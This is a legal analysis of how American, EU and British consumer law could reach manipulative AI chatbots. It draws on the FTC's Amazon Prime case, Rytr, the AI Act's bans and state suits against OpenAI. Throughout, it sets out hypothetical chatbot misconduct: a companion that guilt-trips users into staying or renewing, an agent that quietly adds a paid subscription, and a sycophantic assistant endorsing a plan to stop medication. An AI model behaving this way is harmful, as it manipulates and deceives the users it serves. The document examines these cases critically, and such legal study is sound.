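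Amazon's designers and researchers had objected for years. They proposed "clarity" improvements, and Amazon tried some in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. The FTC alleged that subscriptions fell each time and that executives reversed the changes. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes the allegations about the 2020 attempt. Staff replaced the refusal link with a "No thanks" button, moved the price out of the small print, and put the words "Prime" or "Free Trial" on the button that enrolled people. Two executives cancelled these changes after Prime lost subscribers.

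The reason appears in Amazon's internal messages. At a meeting in 2018, the main question was how many sign-ups Amazon was "willing to lose in order to prevent unintended Prime Signup". In 2019 a senior vice-president told staff to improve the process, but only "while not hurting signups". Amazon judged the Prime team largely by its subscriber numbers and the design team partly by how many customer frustrations it removed, so their disagreement is not surprising. One employee told a vice-president that an unexpected $12.99 charge could be a family's grocery money.

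The tests are strong evidence against the original page, even though a fall in sign-ups does not prove that all the missing customers would have joined by accident. Some may have wanted Prime until they noticed the price, but they would hardly have given informed consent by signing up before they noticed it.

The cancellation figures are harder to interpret. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* mentions leaked documents in which cancellations fell by 14% after Iliad began, but some of the customers who stayed might have accepted a discount and been happy with it. The public version of the complaint omits the percentage who entered Iliad without cancelling. There was more revealing evidence that many customers who started to cancel and failed used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days. Customers whom Amazon had persuaded to stay would probably have ordered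 something.

In Amazon's favor, several employees testified that few people joined unintentionally, and an expert said the page's design made customers more likely to notice the terms. Amazon also presented data showing that people could find and complete the cancellation process, which it said resembled those of other digital services. Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington decided in his *Order* (2025) that a reasonable jury could believe either side about whether customers had consented and whether cancelling was simple.

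Amazon settled the FTC's Prime lawsuit for $2.5 billion in September 2025, two days after opening arguments and before the jury reached a verdict. According to the FTC, $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million people. That is about $43 each, which shows how small harms add up. Neither the company nor its executives admitted guilt (Axios, *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*, 2025). Amazon must now give customers a clear button to decline Prime and let them cancel by the same method they used to join.

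The FTC discovered that it was missing some of its best evidence against Amazon only after *Business Insider* published leaked documents in March 2022. It accused Amazon of marking ordinary business documents as legally privileged and of choosing search terms that would miss the most damaging material. An investigation of an AI company could depend just as heavily on employees who disagree with a decision and put their objections in writing.

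### Which law produced the penalty

Amazon is a weaker precedent for unfairness than the size of the settlement suggests, because only one of the FTC's four counts alleged unfairness. The other three alleged violations of the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. The seller must clearly disclose all the important terms before taking billing information, get express informed consent before charging the customer, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

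Judge Chun agreed with Amazon that the unfairness count would fail if the ROSCA count on consent failed, so he analysed the two together. The one violation he found before trial was narrower: Amazon had collected customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms, and ROSCA requires the terms to come first. The FTC did not have to show substantial injury to prove this violation.

The penalty also depended on ROSCA. The FTC could ask for up to $50,120 for each ROSCA violation, but it generally cannot get a civil penalty for a company's first violation of Section 5 alone. A company that makes users feel guilty without breaking a more specific law therefore faces a lower risk of a civil penalty.

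Many companion subscriptions will fall under ROSCA because they renew automatically. Judge Chun cited 2025 decisions involving the software company Adobe and the bill-payment service Doxo, in which courts took a similarly broad view of the law. Suppose a user types "cancel my subscription" and the companion sends ten messages begging her to reconsider before it gives her the link. The FTC could argue that this is not a simple way to stop the charges, but it could not make that argument if she had only said goodnight.

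The FTC tried to extend these protections with its 2024 "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have made cancelling as easy as signing up across a much wider range of subscriptions. In July 2025, shortly before most of the rule was due to take effect, a federal appeals court struck it down because the FTC had not published a preliminary analysis of its costs and alternatives. The law requires this analysis for rules that affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. The court did not decide that the FTC lacked the power to make such a rule, and the agency later invited comments on a petition asking it to try again.

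ROSCA remained in force after the decision. Two months later, Judge Chun rejected Amazon's argument that the 2024 rule's wider definition showed that the 2010 law did not cover Prime. He did not see how later rulemaking could change the meaning of an older statute. The settlement's requirements resemble parts of the 2024 rule but bind only Amazon. According to the legal news site National Law Review, they will shape the company's operations for the next decade.

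### From screens to conversation

In a May 2023 post called "The Luring Test", FTC staff warned that companies could use generative AI to steer people unfairly or deceptively into harmful decisions about matters such as money, health and housing. The post was only staff guidance, but it treated a conversation as a kind of design, which is the step needed to apply the older cases to chatbots.

In 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, published a taxonomy of 37 dark patterns in chatbots. The FTC's cases cover a smaller range. In its complaint against Amazon, the agency named six patterns, each of which could have an equivalent in a conversation.

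| Pattern | What the FTC alleged about Amazon | Possible equivalent in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Forced action | Shoppers had to accept or refuse Prime before they could check out | It will not answer until the user responds to an upgrade offer |
| Interface interference | The page repeated "free shipping" and put the price in small print | It mentions the free trial in every reply and the price once |
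| Obstruction | Cancelling took four pages and six clicks | It asks a long series of questions before it cancels a plan |
| Misdirection | A button about free shipping enrolled people in Prime | It offers to "speed things up", and a yes starts a paid plan |
| Sneaking | The shopping cart did not show Prime's price or renewal terms | It books a trip and adds a renewing subscription without mentioning it |
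| Confirmshaming | People had to state that they did not want fast, free shipping | It tells a user who is leaving that it will be hurt |

The first five would be fairly ordinary cases if they led to charges users had not agreed to. An AI agent with a saved payment card could cause the same harm as Fortnite's buttons, and the FTC could use much the same argument. The agency would have to examine many conversations instead of a few screens, because the wording would vary, but bank statements would still show the injury.

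Confirmshaming is the dark pattern closest to the companion's plea. The FTC defines it as emotive wording that makes users feel guilty about the option the company dislikes, and the settlement bars Amazon from using a button that says "No, I don't want Free Shipping". But confirmshaming was a minor part of a large case about unwanted charges, and no court decided whether it is unlawful by itself. The companion's plea is probably much more powerful, since it comes from a character that has talked to the user for months. But the legal case against it is weaker, because a user who wants to go to bed is not refusing a purchase.

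Some harmful behaviour by chatbots has no close counterpart in these cases. For example, an assistant that endorses a user's plan to stop taking prescribed medication causes no mistaken charges. Unfairness still fits this behaviour better than undue influence, because the FTC can act without a contract to set aside and can treat a serious health risk as substantial injury. The user could avoid the harm by asking a doctor, but he may see no reason to if he believes the assistant has assessed his plan honestly. It would be harder to show that the assistant's agreement made him more likely to stop, since he already intended to.

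### Sixty thousand extra renewals

Suppose the companion has 4 million subscribers who pay $12 a month. The company randomly gives some of them a version that says it will be hurt when they log off, and their monthly renewal rate is 1.5 percentage points higher than everyone else's. Giving that version to all subscribers would add 60,000 renewals and $720,000 a month. These numbers are invented, but researchers have run experiments on companions' farewells.

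The average loss of 18 cents per subscriber is misleading because most subscribers would have renewed or left anyway, while 60,000 each paid $12 that they would otherwise have kept. Under the 1980 statement, the FTC can add those payments together.

The FTC cannot call the whole $720,000 an injury. Many of Amazon's customers did not know they had joined Prime, whereas these users know what they are paying for and get another month of conversation. Some may be glad they stayed. The company cannot identify which individuals renewed because of the plea, but it can compare the two groups. If the plea would produce 20,000 more paying subscribers who never open the app during the month, customers get nothing for $240,000 of the extra revenue. The other 40,000 renewals are ambiguous. Continued use was a sign of satisfaction with Prime, but a person can keep talking to a companion because she feels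 guilty. The FTC would need to ask these users in a survey whether they had wanted to leave.

Neither the guilt itself nor one late night would ordinarily count as substantial injury. The FTC would have a stronger case with evidence that the companion regularly kept people awake and that their health or work suffered. A companion that pleads at 1 a.m. with someone who has to work in the morning is more like the late-night debt collector than like a tasteless advertisement.

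The company's best defence is that users can avoid the injury. A user can close the app in a second, whereas the dance studio's salesmen effectively locked customers in. After the first plea, the user knows what to expect. The company could also argue that nearly everyone made their own decision, since the renewal rate moved by only 1.5 points.

This last point is weaker than it seems, because plenty of shoppers found Amazon's refusal link and the page still harmed those who didn't. The FTC's better argument is that the company's plea makes it feel cruel to leave, which is the very act that would avoid the harm. The argument is strong when the user has become dependent on the companion and the company knows it. It is less convincing for the software engineer who feels a little guilty and stays for another 40 minutes. The FTC usually treats adults as capable of resisting a little guilt, and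 if it did not, charities that appeal to guilt could also face unfairness claims.

Timing could change the result. If the company used the plea mainly in the three days before renewal, or on users who had opened the cancellation page, it would be hard to believe that the purpose was to make the character more realistic. A setting that turned the pleas off would help the company's defense, but only if it were easy to find, unlike the refund link in Fortnite.

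The company would have the most difficulty with the benefits part of the test. The FTC has to weigh the benefits of the plea, not of the whole product, so it would not be enough that many users would find an emotional companion more enjoyable than a bland one. The companion could be warm and still let the user go by saying "Sleep well, and tell me tomorrow how the interview went", and users who want a jealous or tragic character could ask for one. The $720,000 benefits the company, and it helps consumers only to the extent that the company spends it on better service or lower prices.

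FTC commissioners had a similar disagreement in 2014, when Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million for purchases by children. After a parent entered a password, Apple let anyone using the device make more purchases for 15 minutes without re-entering it, and did not explain this. Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented because the arrangement was convenient for many customers and harmed relatively few. The majority answered that Apple could have kept the 15-minute window and told parents about it. The same reasoning works against the plea, because the company could remove it and keep nearly everything people like about the companion. However, disclosure would have solved Apple's problem but would do little about users' guilt.

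The FTC could probably prove that the plea has few benefits and that some users paid for months they did not want, but it might well lose on whether those users could have avoided paying. European rules on aggressive selling deal with pressure more directly, and several American states have sued chatbot companies under their own laws.

### Rytr and proof of injury

The company in this example measured the effect of its plea. The FTC's dispute over Rytr, an AI writing assistant, shows how difficult a case can become without such measurements.

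Rytr had a feature that wrote customer reviews. A user could enter a few words about a product and get a detailed review with specific claims unrelated to those words. The FTC said some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. In 2024 the agency accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive consumers, and of acting unfairly because the feature was likely to fill the market with fake reviews and had little legitimate use. Rytr agreed to an order that barred it from selling any service for generating reviews.

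The vote was three to two. The dissenting commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, objected that the FTC had not shown that anyone had published a false review written with the tool. A business might use it to help a real customer write an honest review, and the customer could correct the details. Ferguson thought the majority was punishing a company for a tool that somebody else might misuse. By December 2025 he was chairman, and the FTC set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

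The dissenters had a good point about the evidence. An unpublished review injures nobody, and the FTC could have searched shopping websites for the same text. But section 45(n) covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the agency can act before anyone is injured. A subscriber who generates 10,000 reviews is unlikely to be describing personal experiences, and the majority could reasonably infer that many of the reviews would be published.

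Ferguson's FTC had announced the Amazon settlement three months earlier, so it was not opposed to dark-pattern cases in general. Amazon's records contained years of tests and complaints about charges that customers had actually paid, whereas the injury in Rytr's case depended on what subscribers did with the text after they left the website.

The companion is closer to Amazon on this point, because its words directly affect the person who pays. The FTC would still find it hard to stop the plea before the company had tested it, because the agency would have to rely on experiments with other companions, and the company would reply that its own users are different.

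## European and British law: aggressive practices and the AI Act's ban

An AI companion that tells its user it will be hurt if she leaves is hard to challenge under American law, because the FTC has to prove a substantial injury that she could not reasonably have avoided. European consumer law fits this case better because it prohibits aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to impair a consumer's freedom of choice. An authority can stop such a practice without proving that anybody lost money, but the law covers only decisions connected with a product. The European Union's AI Act also bans some manipulative AI systems, but only where significant harm is likely.

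### Misleading and aggressive practices

The consumer rules come from the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which member states must write into their own law. An annex lists practices that are always unfair. Any other practice is unfair if it is misleading or aggressive, or if it both falls short of the care consumers can expect from an honest trader and materially distorts their economic behaviour.

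The rules on misleading practices resemble the American law of deception. They expressly cover misleading impressions of a trader's motives, and a trader who hides the commercial purpose of a practice misleads by omission, so the secret commission on the $240 hotel should be an easy case. Since 2022 the annex has also banned search results that do not clearly disclose payments for a higher ranking, though a company might argue that a request to a chatbot is not a search.

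To show that a practice is aggressive, an authority must prove harassment, coercion or undue influence. It must also show that this significantly impaired the average consumer's freedom of choice, or was likely to, and so led to a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. Article 2(j) defines undue influence as "exploiting a position of power" over a consumer to apply pressure, with or without force, in a way that makes the consumer much less able to make an informed decision.

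Undue influence in the law on aggressive practices differs from the English doctrine of the same name. It requires pressure, but the consumer need not have trusted the trader. An AI companion that gently mentions a $6,000 plan to a man who does whatever it suggests may be abusing his trust without pressuring him.

Under Article 9, courts and authorities consider the timing, location, nature and persistence of the practice, any threatening or abusive language, and any threat to do something the trader could not legally do. They also consider whether the trader put onerous obstacles in the way of a consumer who wanted to cancel or switch, and whether it exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. That last factor would fit an AI companion that suggests a purchase just after its user mentions a death. However, the trader has to be aware of the misfortune, which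 would be a problem if no one at the company had read the conversation, as it is under the Australian casino case *Kakavas*.

An authority can order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence. Since 2022, EU member states have also had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies including compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or the end of the contract. The lonely man of 79 could therefore ask for more than his $6,000 back, although each country sets its own conditions.

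### The average consumer and the vulnerable consumer

Courts judge most practices by their effect on an average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". National judges decide how such a person would typically react. The test is not statistical, so they do not need a survey. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, judges consider the average member of that group instead.

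A separate provision protects people whom the trader did not target. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable to it, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. Courts then judge the practice by its likely effect on the average member of that group. The directive mentions vulnerability due to mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. The man of 79 may qualify, but a healthy widower of 45 fits none of these descriptions.

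The European Commission, the EU's executive, has tried to loosen the categories. Its 2021 guidance on the directive calls vulnerability "dynamic and situational", as the law firm Wiggin (2022) reports, a description that could cover a man who has just lost his wife. Terryn and Martos Marquez, in *AI and Consumer Protection*, note that the guidance also treats the directive's list of characteristics as incomplete. They argue that this is still not enough, because most or all consumers are potentially vulnerable in digital markets that companies design and automate.

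Nearly everyone probably has some weakness a company could exploit online, but if every consumer counts as vulnerable, a separate provision for vulnerable consumers is redundant. It would be simpler to change what courts assume about the average consumer. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, took a small step in that direction in 2024.

### What counts as pressure

The step came in the latest of three cases about ordinary selling, which together show how much pressure the law requires before a practice counts as aggressive. The earliest is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Wind Tre* (2018). Italy's competition authority had fined two mobile phone companies, Wind €200,000 and Vodafone €250,000, for selling SIM cards with voicemail and internet services already active. Customers were charged for using these services unless they asked to have them turned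 off. The authority found that the companies had not told buyers about the services or their cost. Some phones could go online and run up charges without their owners knowing.

The court held that a consumer who does not know that a service exists, or what it costs, has not freely chosen it. This was so even though customers had to dial a number to hear voicemail and could in theory have switched the service off. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that books a trip and adds a paid subscription without telling the user. But the court relied on the annex, which bans demanding payment for things a consumer never requested, and saw no need to consider undue influence.

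The court did consider undue influence a year later, in a case about the Polish telecoms company Orange Polska. Customers arranged a contract online or by telephone, and a courier then brought the papers and waited while they decided whether to sign. According to Recent Developments in European Consumer Law's *ECJ in Orange Polska* (2019), a blog post on the judgment, the court held that this was not aggressive in itself, even if the customer had been unable to read the terms beforehand. The court described undue influence as pressure, lawful or not, that brings about "the forced conditioning of the consumer's will".

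The courier would also have to do something that made the customer uncomfortable and confused their thinking. For example, he might warn that anyone who signed later would get worse terms or have their service suspended, or say that his employer could give him a poor assessment if the customer refused or delayed.

The poor assessment is the most useful example for AI companions. The courier makes the customer feel responsible for what will happen to the courier, as the companion does when it says it will be hurt. He does not threaten the customer, and what he says may be true. The annex similarly bans telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they do not buy. European law therefore already treats some guilt trips as aggressive, although both examples involve a person with something to lose and a customer who is deciding about a contract.

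The blog post criticises the judgment for being too restrictive and for not explaining how much pressure a consumer is expected to withstand. The second criticism is fair, because a company can tell from the judgment that a courier may wait while the consumer decides and that a courier who pleads may not be acceptable, but it cannot tell whether one mild plea would make the practice aggressive.

The 2024 case, *Compass Banca*, concerned pressure that came only from how a company presented an offer. An Italian bank offered personal loans together with insurance against risks unrelated to the loan. The insurance was optional, but the competition authority found that many borrowers thought the two came as a package. The authority wanted the bank to leave seven days between the signing of the loan and insurance contracts (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025, *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*). The bank considered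 this disproportionate and offered other commitments. The authority rejected them and, in 2019, fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice.

An Italian court then asked whether the average consumer was still the perfectly rational person of economic theory. The Court of Justice answered that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, meaning predictable errors of judgement. But a risk of bias does not make a practice unfair unless someone establishes that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular situation. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the ruling, the court also held that offering a loan and insurance together is not in itself pressure, even if the presentation is likely to bias people.

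Hinrichs and De Hert call this a cautious update and expect national courts to apply it differently. The standard is still hard to meet for an authority that has only a transcript and a theory about human psychology. It is easier to meet if the company ran its own experiment, as the companion's developer did when it compared renewal rates with and without the plea.

The court also accepted that an authority may impose a cooling-off period once it has established that a practice is unfair, if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. A week's delay would suit the lifetime plan, but it would not help someone who only wants to log off.

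### Is staying in a chat a transactional decision?

The directive protects transactional decisions, which are decisions about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right, including decisions not to act. Digital services are products, so a user makes a transactional decision if she renews her subscription because the companion begged her to stay, or gives up trying to cancel. It is less clear that she makes one if she has already paid for the month and keeps chatting for another 40 minutes.

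In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court of Justice interpreted "transactional decision" broadly to include decisions directly related to a purchase, such as the decision to enter a shop. The Commission's 2021 guidance goes further and includes decisions to continue using a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. On that view, the decision to stay in a chat should also count.

The guidance does not bind courts, and its reasoning is most convincing when the company earns money from attention, because a user who keeps scrolling sees more advertisements. A user on a flat subscription without advertisements pays nothing extra for another 40 minutes, and the company pays for the computing. Against such a company, an authority would do better to argue that the plea is meant to sell next month's subscription. The higher renewal rate in the invented experiment is some evidence of a link between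 the farewell and a payment.

The authority would also have to show that the company exploited a position of power. A user who has confided in a companion for months may find it very hard to disappoint the character, and the company controls what the character says. That could reasonably count as power over the user. The company has much less power over someone who downloaded the app last week.

It is also not obvious that the plea significantly impairs an average adult's freedom of choice. An authority would probably lose a case about one wistful sentence. It would have a good case if the companion pleaded repeatedly after the user tried to cancel, because Article 9 covers persistence and obstacles to ending a contract. It would also have a better case if the company marketed the companion to lonely people, because the court would then ask how the average lonely user responds.

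This is still an easier route than the FTC's three-part unfairness test. But the directive is meant to protect consumers' economic interests, so without a convincing link to a transactional decision, the case would fail even if the companion had kept thousands of people awake.

### The AI Act's ban

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, can apply without a transaction. Article 5 prohibits several uses of AI, including two kinds of manipulation. These prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*).

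| Element | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Objective or effect | Material distortion of behaviour | Material distortion of behaviour |
| Informed decision | The system appreciably impairs a person's ability to make one, and so causes a decision the person would not otherwise have made | No separate requirement |
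| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

The European Commission published its interpretation of the prohibitions in February 2025, in the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding. National authorities enforce the prohibitions on their own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone can make. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission thinks the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly.

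Lawyers have disagreed about what intent the ban requires. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidelines as requiring an intention to cause significant harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads them as requiring no human intention to deceive, so long as the system uses manipulative techniques. Intent to harm and intent to deceive are different questions, but the Act largely answers both. Article 5 covers systems that have the "effect" of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, and the Act's preamble states that a company need not intend significant harm if its manipulative practice causes such harm. It is still arguable whether the word "purposefully" in Article 5 covers manipulative techniques that nobody chose.

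The guidelines' account of material distortion draws on consumer law, so cases like *Compass Banca* may influence how authorities apply the AI Act. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. A system that is not reasonably likely to cause significant harm is in principle outside the prohibitions, however manipulative it is. The secret hotel commission would almost certainly be outside them, because $60 a night is not a significant harm for most travellers.

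The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. DLA Piper summarises this as persuasion that may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but explains the system's aims and how it works. Wiggin notes that consent and respect for the user's autonomy matter too. The Commission considers personalised advertising "not inherently manipulative", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

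The assistant that tells a smoker frightening true stories should count as a lawful persuader, because the smoker asked for help quitting and knows why the assistant is telling them. If a nicotine gum company were secretly paying for the stories, the persuasion would no longer be transparent, but it would probably still fall outside the AI Act's ban because swapping cigarettes for gum is unlikely to do significant harm. The directive's rules on hidden commercial purposes would be a better basis for action.

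Article 5(1)(b) requires the exploitation of a vulnerability but no special technique. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, another law firm's summary, mentions AI toys that encourage children to take risks and systems that use addictive patterns of reward. It also reports that the Commission considers AI companions unlikely to cause significant harm if they are designed to increase engagement without manipulation. A company whose companion pleads with users could not easily rely on this example. But a regulator would still have to show that the pleas caused significant harm, and a few late nights would not be enough.

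The Act's list of vulnerabilities fits companion chatbots poorly. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) describes "emergent vulnerabilities", which develop during a relationship with a chatbot and which nobody could fully specify in advance. A user who is not old, disabled or poor when he downloads the app may become dependent on it six months later. A regulator could call his isolation a specific social situation, but the preamble's examples, extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, suggest that the legislators had more stable conditions in mind.

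### The assistant that agrees

The assistant that keeps endorsing a user's plan to cut off his family and stop taking prescribed medication is a better test of Article 5 than the farewell, because the likely harm is much greater. Depending on the drug, stopping suddenly can cause a relapse, a seizure or death, which are plainly significant harms. It is harder to say whether losing contact with his family harms him, since some people have good reasons to leave theirs.

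Whether the assistant uses a manipulative technique is less clear. It agrees with the user because its training rewarded answers that users liked, and it does not threaten him or conceal a sponsor. A regulator could argue that constant agreement and praise exploit people's wish to hear that they are right. The company would reply that nobody chose this as a technique, so it cannot be purposeful. That reply is not decisive on DLA Piper's reading of the guidelines, but a court that interprets the ban narrowly might accept it.

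The regulator could strengthen its case by asking the assistant the same question about the same drug many times, sometimes as a patient who wants to stop taking it and sometimes as one who wants to continue. If the assistant told both patients they were right, its answers would depend on what the patient wanted to hear and not on the medicine. This would look much more like a technique than a single mistaken answer about side effects would.

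The regulator would also have to show that the assistant changed the decision of a user who arrived with the plan. The transcripts might show that he was hesitating until the assistant reassured him. If he had already thrown the pills away, the case would be very weak.

If he takes the medication for a psychiatric disability, the regulator could use Article 5(1)(b) instead. It would not need to identify a manipulative technique, but it would still need to show that the system exploited his disability. An assistant that agrees with every user about everything does not obviously exploit his disability, even though its agreement is more dangerous to him than to most people.

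In its guidelines, the European Commission uses a general-purpose chatbot as an example and expects its provider to take proportionate measures against manipulative behaviour before release, such as safer design, technical safeguards and more control for users. This helps the regulator against a careless company. If a company found harmful agreement in its own tests and released the model unchanged, it would have trouble arguing that the problem was unforeseeable. It would be in a much better position if it had tested for the problem and reduced it, even if some harmful replies remained.

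Teo and colleagues argue that the AI Act is generally a poor fit for companion chatbots because of the timing of the harm, the role of intention and the importance of the relationship. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends amending the Act to clearly recognise psychological damage from dependency and emotional manipulation, without requiring physical harm. The guidelines already count psychological harm, so the amendment would mostly remove doubt, but it would be worth making because courts do not have to follow the guidelines.

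### Manipulative interfaces and the planned Digital Fairness Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, most closely describes the farewell. It forbids online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A platform can breach it even if the user buys nothing and suffers no significant harm.

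Most chatbots are probably not online platforms. The law defines a platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public at their request. A companion app that holds private conversations does not do this. A social network does, so a regulator could try to apply Article 25 to a companion built into one, although the network might argue that the private chat is a separate service. The same plea could therefore be unlawful inside a social network and lawful in a standalone app, which makes little sense from the user's point of view. Article 25 also exempts small companies and practices that the consumer directive already covers.

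The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that could close some of these gaps. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) lists the subjects of the public consultation, including design that keeps people using a service or spending money, advertising that exploits personal problems or negative mental states, and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. According to Europe.Table's *Digital Fairness Act* (2025), the consultation showed broad support for binding rules, especially on dark patterns and addictive design, and the Commission planned to present its proposal at the end of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, so companion users are unlikely to gain new rights soon.

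In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), the consumer organisation BEUC proposes redefining the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online, adjusting the burden of proof, and applying the 2005 directive to unfair practices regardless of the type of harm. The last change would matter most for the farewell, because an authority could rely on lost sleep or distress without connecting it to a renewal. BEUC would also have companies switch off by default any feature that may cause addiction-like behaviour, which could include the companion's pleas.

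### The United Kingdom

Britain has kept the directive's approach since leaving the EU, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) explains that the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations implementing the directive, and that its provisions are equivalent. Under the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Unfair commercial practices*, commercial practices include anything a trader does that could affect consumers and their decisions.

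The 2024 Act improved enforcement by letting the CMA decide for itself that a firm has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Previously, the CMA had to go to court. The Act also recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age, health or credulity. This wording is better for the recently widowed man of 45 than the EU directive's, because he would not have to rely on the Commission's guidance.

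Critics think the law still leaves large gaps. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, describes a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, and the law firm AWO. They tested British law against four scenarios:

- a wellbeing assistant that fails to notice a user's mental health getting worse;
- a personal assistant that makes purchases and investments against the user's financial interests;
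- a legal advice assistant that gives wrong answers about housing or benefits;
- a companion that gradually moves a user towards more intolerant political views.

In all four, they struggled to find an effective way for the user to get redress. Some protections depend on conditions that a company can avoid meeting. For example, an assistant counts as a medical device only if it is intended for a medical purpose, so one that a company sells for "wellbeing or emotional support" is unlikely to qualify. Data protection law entitles users to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an explanation of what the assistant did in their case. A user who sues may also have to prove that the developer fell below a standard of care that nobody has yet properly defined.

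These criticisms are most convincing about claims by individuals. The 2024 Act offers more help with the purchasing assistant than the study's overall conclusion suggests, because the CMA can investigate and fine a company that steers its customers, without any customer having to work out what went wrong. It offers much less help with the political companion or the neglected mental health problem, where the user may never make a decision about a product. The same is true of the assistant that endorses a plan to stop taking medication. In Britain, its user would have to rely mainly on older law about negligence and defective products, after first finding out why the assistant kept agreeing with him.

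## The lawsuits over chatbots so far

Between June and November 2026, at least eleven American states sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, mostly under their own consumer protection laws. Families had already sued OpenAI and the makers of AI companions over deaths and injuries. Some claims are that a company misled the public about its chatbot's safety. Others are that the chatbot itself exploited its users, and these are much closer to manipulation.

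### State consumer protection statutes

Every state has a statute that resembles Section 5 of the FTC Act, and many courts look to the federal tests for deception and unfairness when they apply these statutes. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but most state statutes let both the state attorney general and individual consumers sue.

States can also usually ask for a civil penalty the first time a company breaks the law, which the FTC generally cannot do under Section 5 alone. In Florida the maximum is $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as a violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. A judge might award far less, but the risk gives a company a strong reason to settle.

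Some states, including Arkansas, Florida, Idaho and Kansas, also ban unconscionable practices. Kansas courts must consider whether a supplier took advantage of a consumer who could not reasonably protect their own interests because of infirmity, ignorance or a similar factor. This is close to the Australian idea of special disadvantage, except that in Kansas the supplier need only have had reason to know of the weakness. The company behind an AI companion would therefore find it harder to escape liability by saying that no employee had read the user's messages.

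Florida's courts have also used a looser test of unfairness than the FTC's. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites a decision under which a practice is unfair if it goes against settled public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". The FTC gave up a similar test in 1980. Because of the "or", a court could call it oppressive for a companion chatbot to tell a user it will be hurt if she leaves, without measuring her injury. But the complaint also cites a 2014 decision that used the modern federal test, and argues that OpenAI's conduct is unfair under that test too, so the state's case evidently doesn't depend on the looser one.

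### The states against OpenAI

Florida sued first, on 1 June, and named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their own suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these eight states coordinated their cases and used the same lawyers and long identical passages, but each filed in its own courts. Later that month, Texas sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT is addictive to children and often gives harmful advice (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

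A similar strategy had just worked against Meta. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The agreement ended a trial over teenage addiction to social media and settled claims by nearly every state. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, but a settlement binds only the company that signs it. If OpenAI also settles, its users may get a safer product, but other chatbot companies still won't know what the law requires of them.

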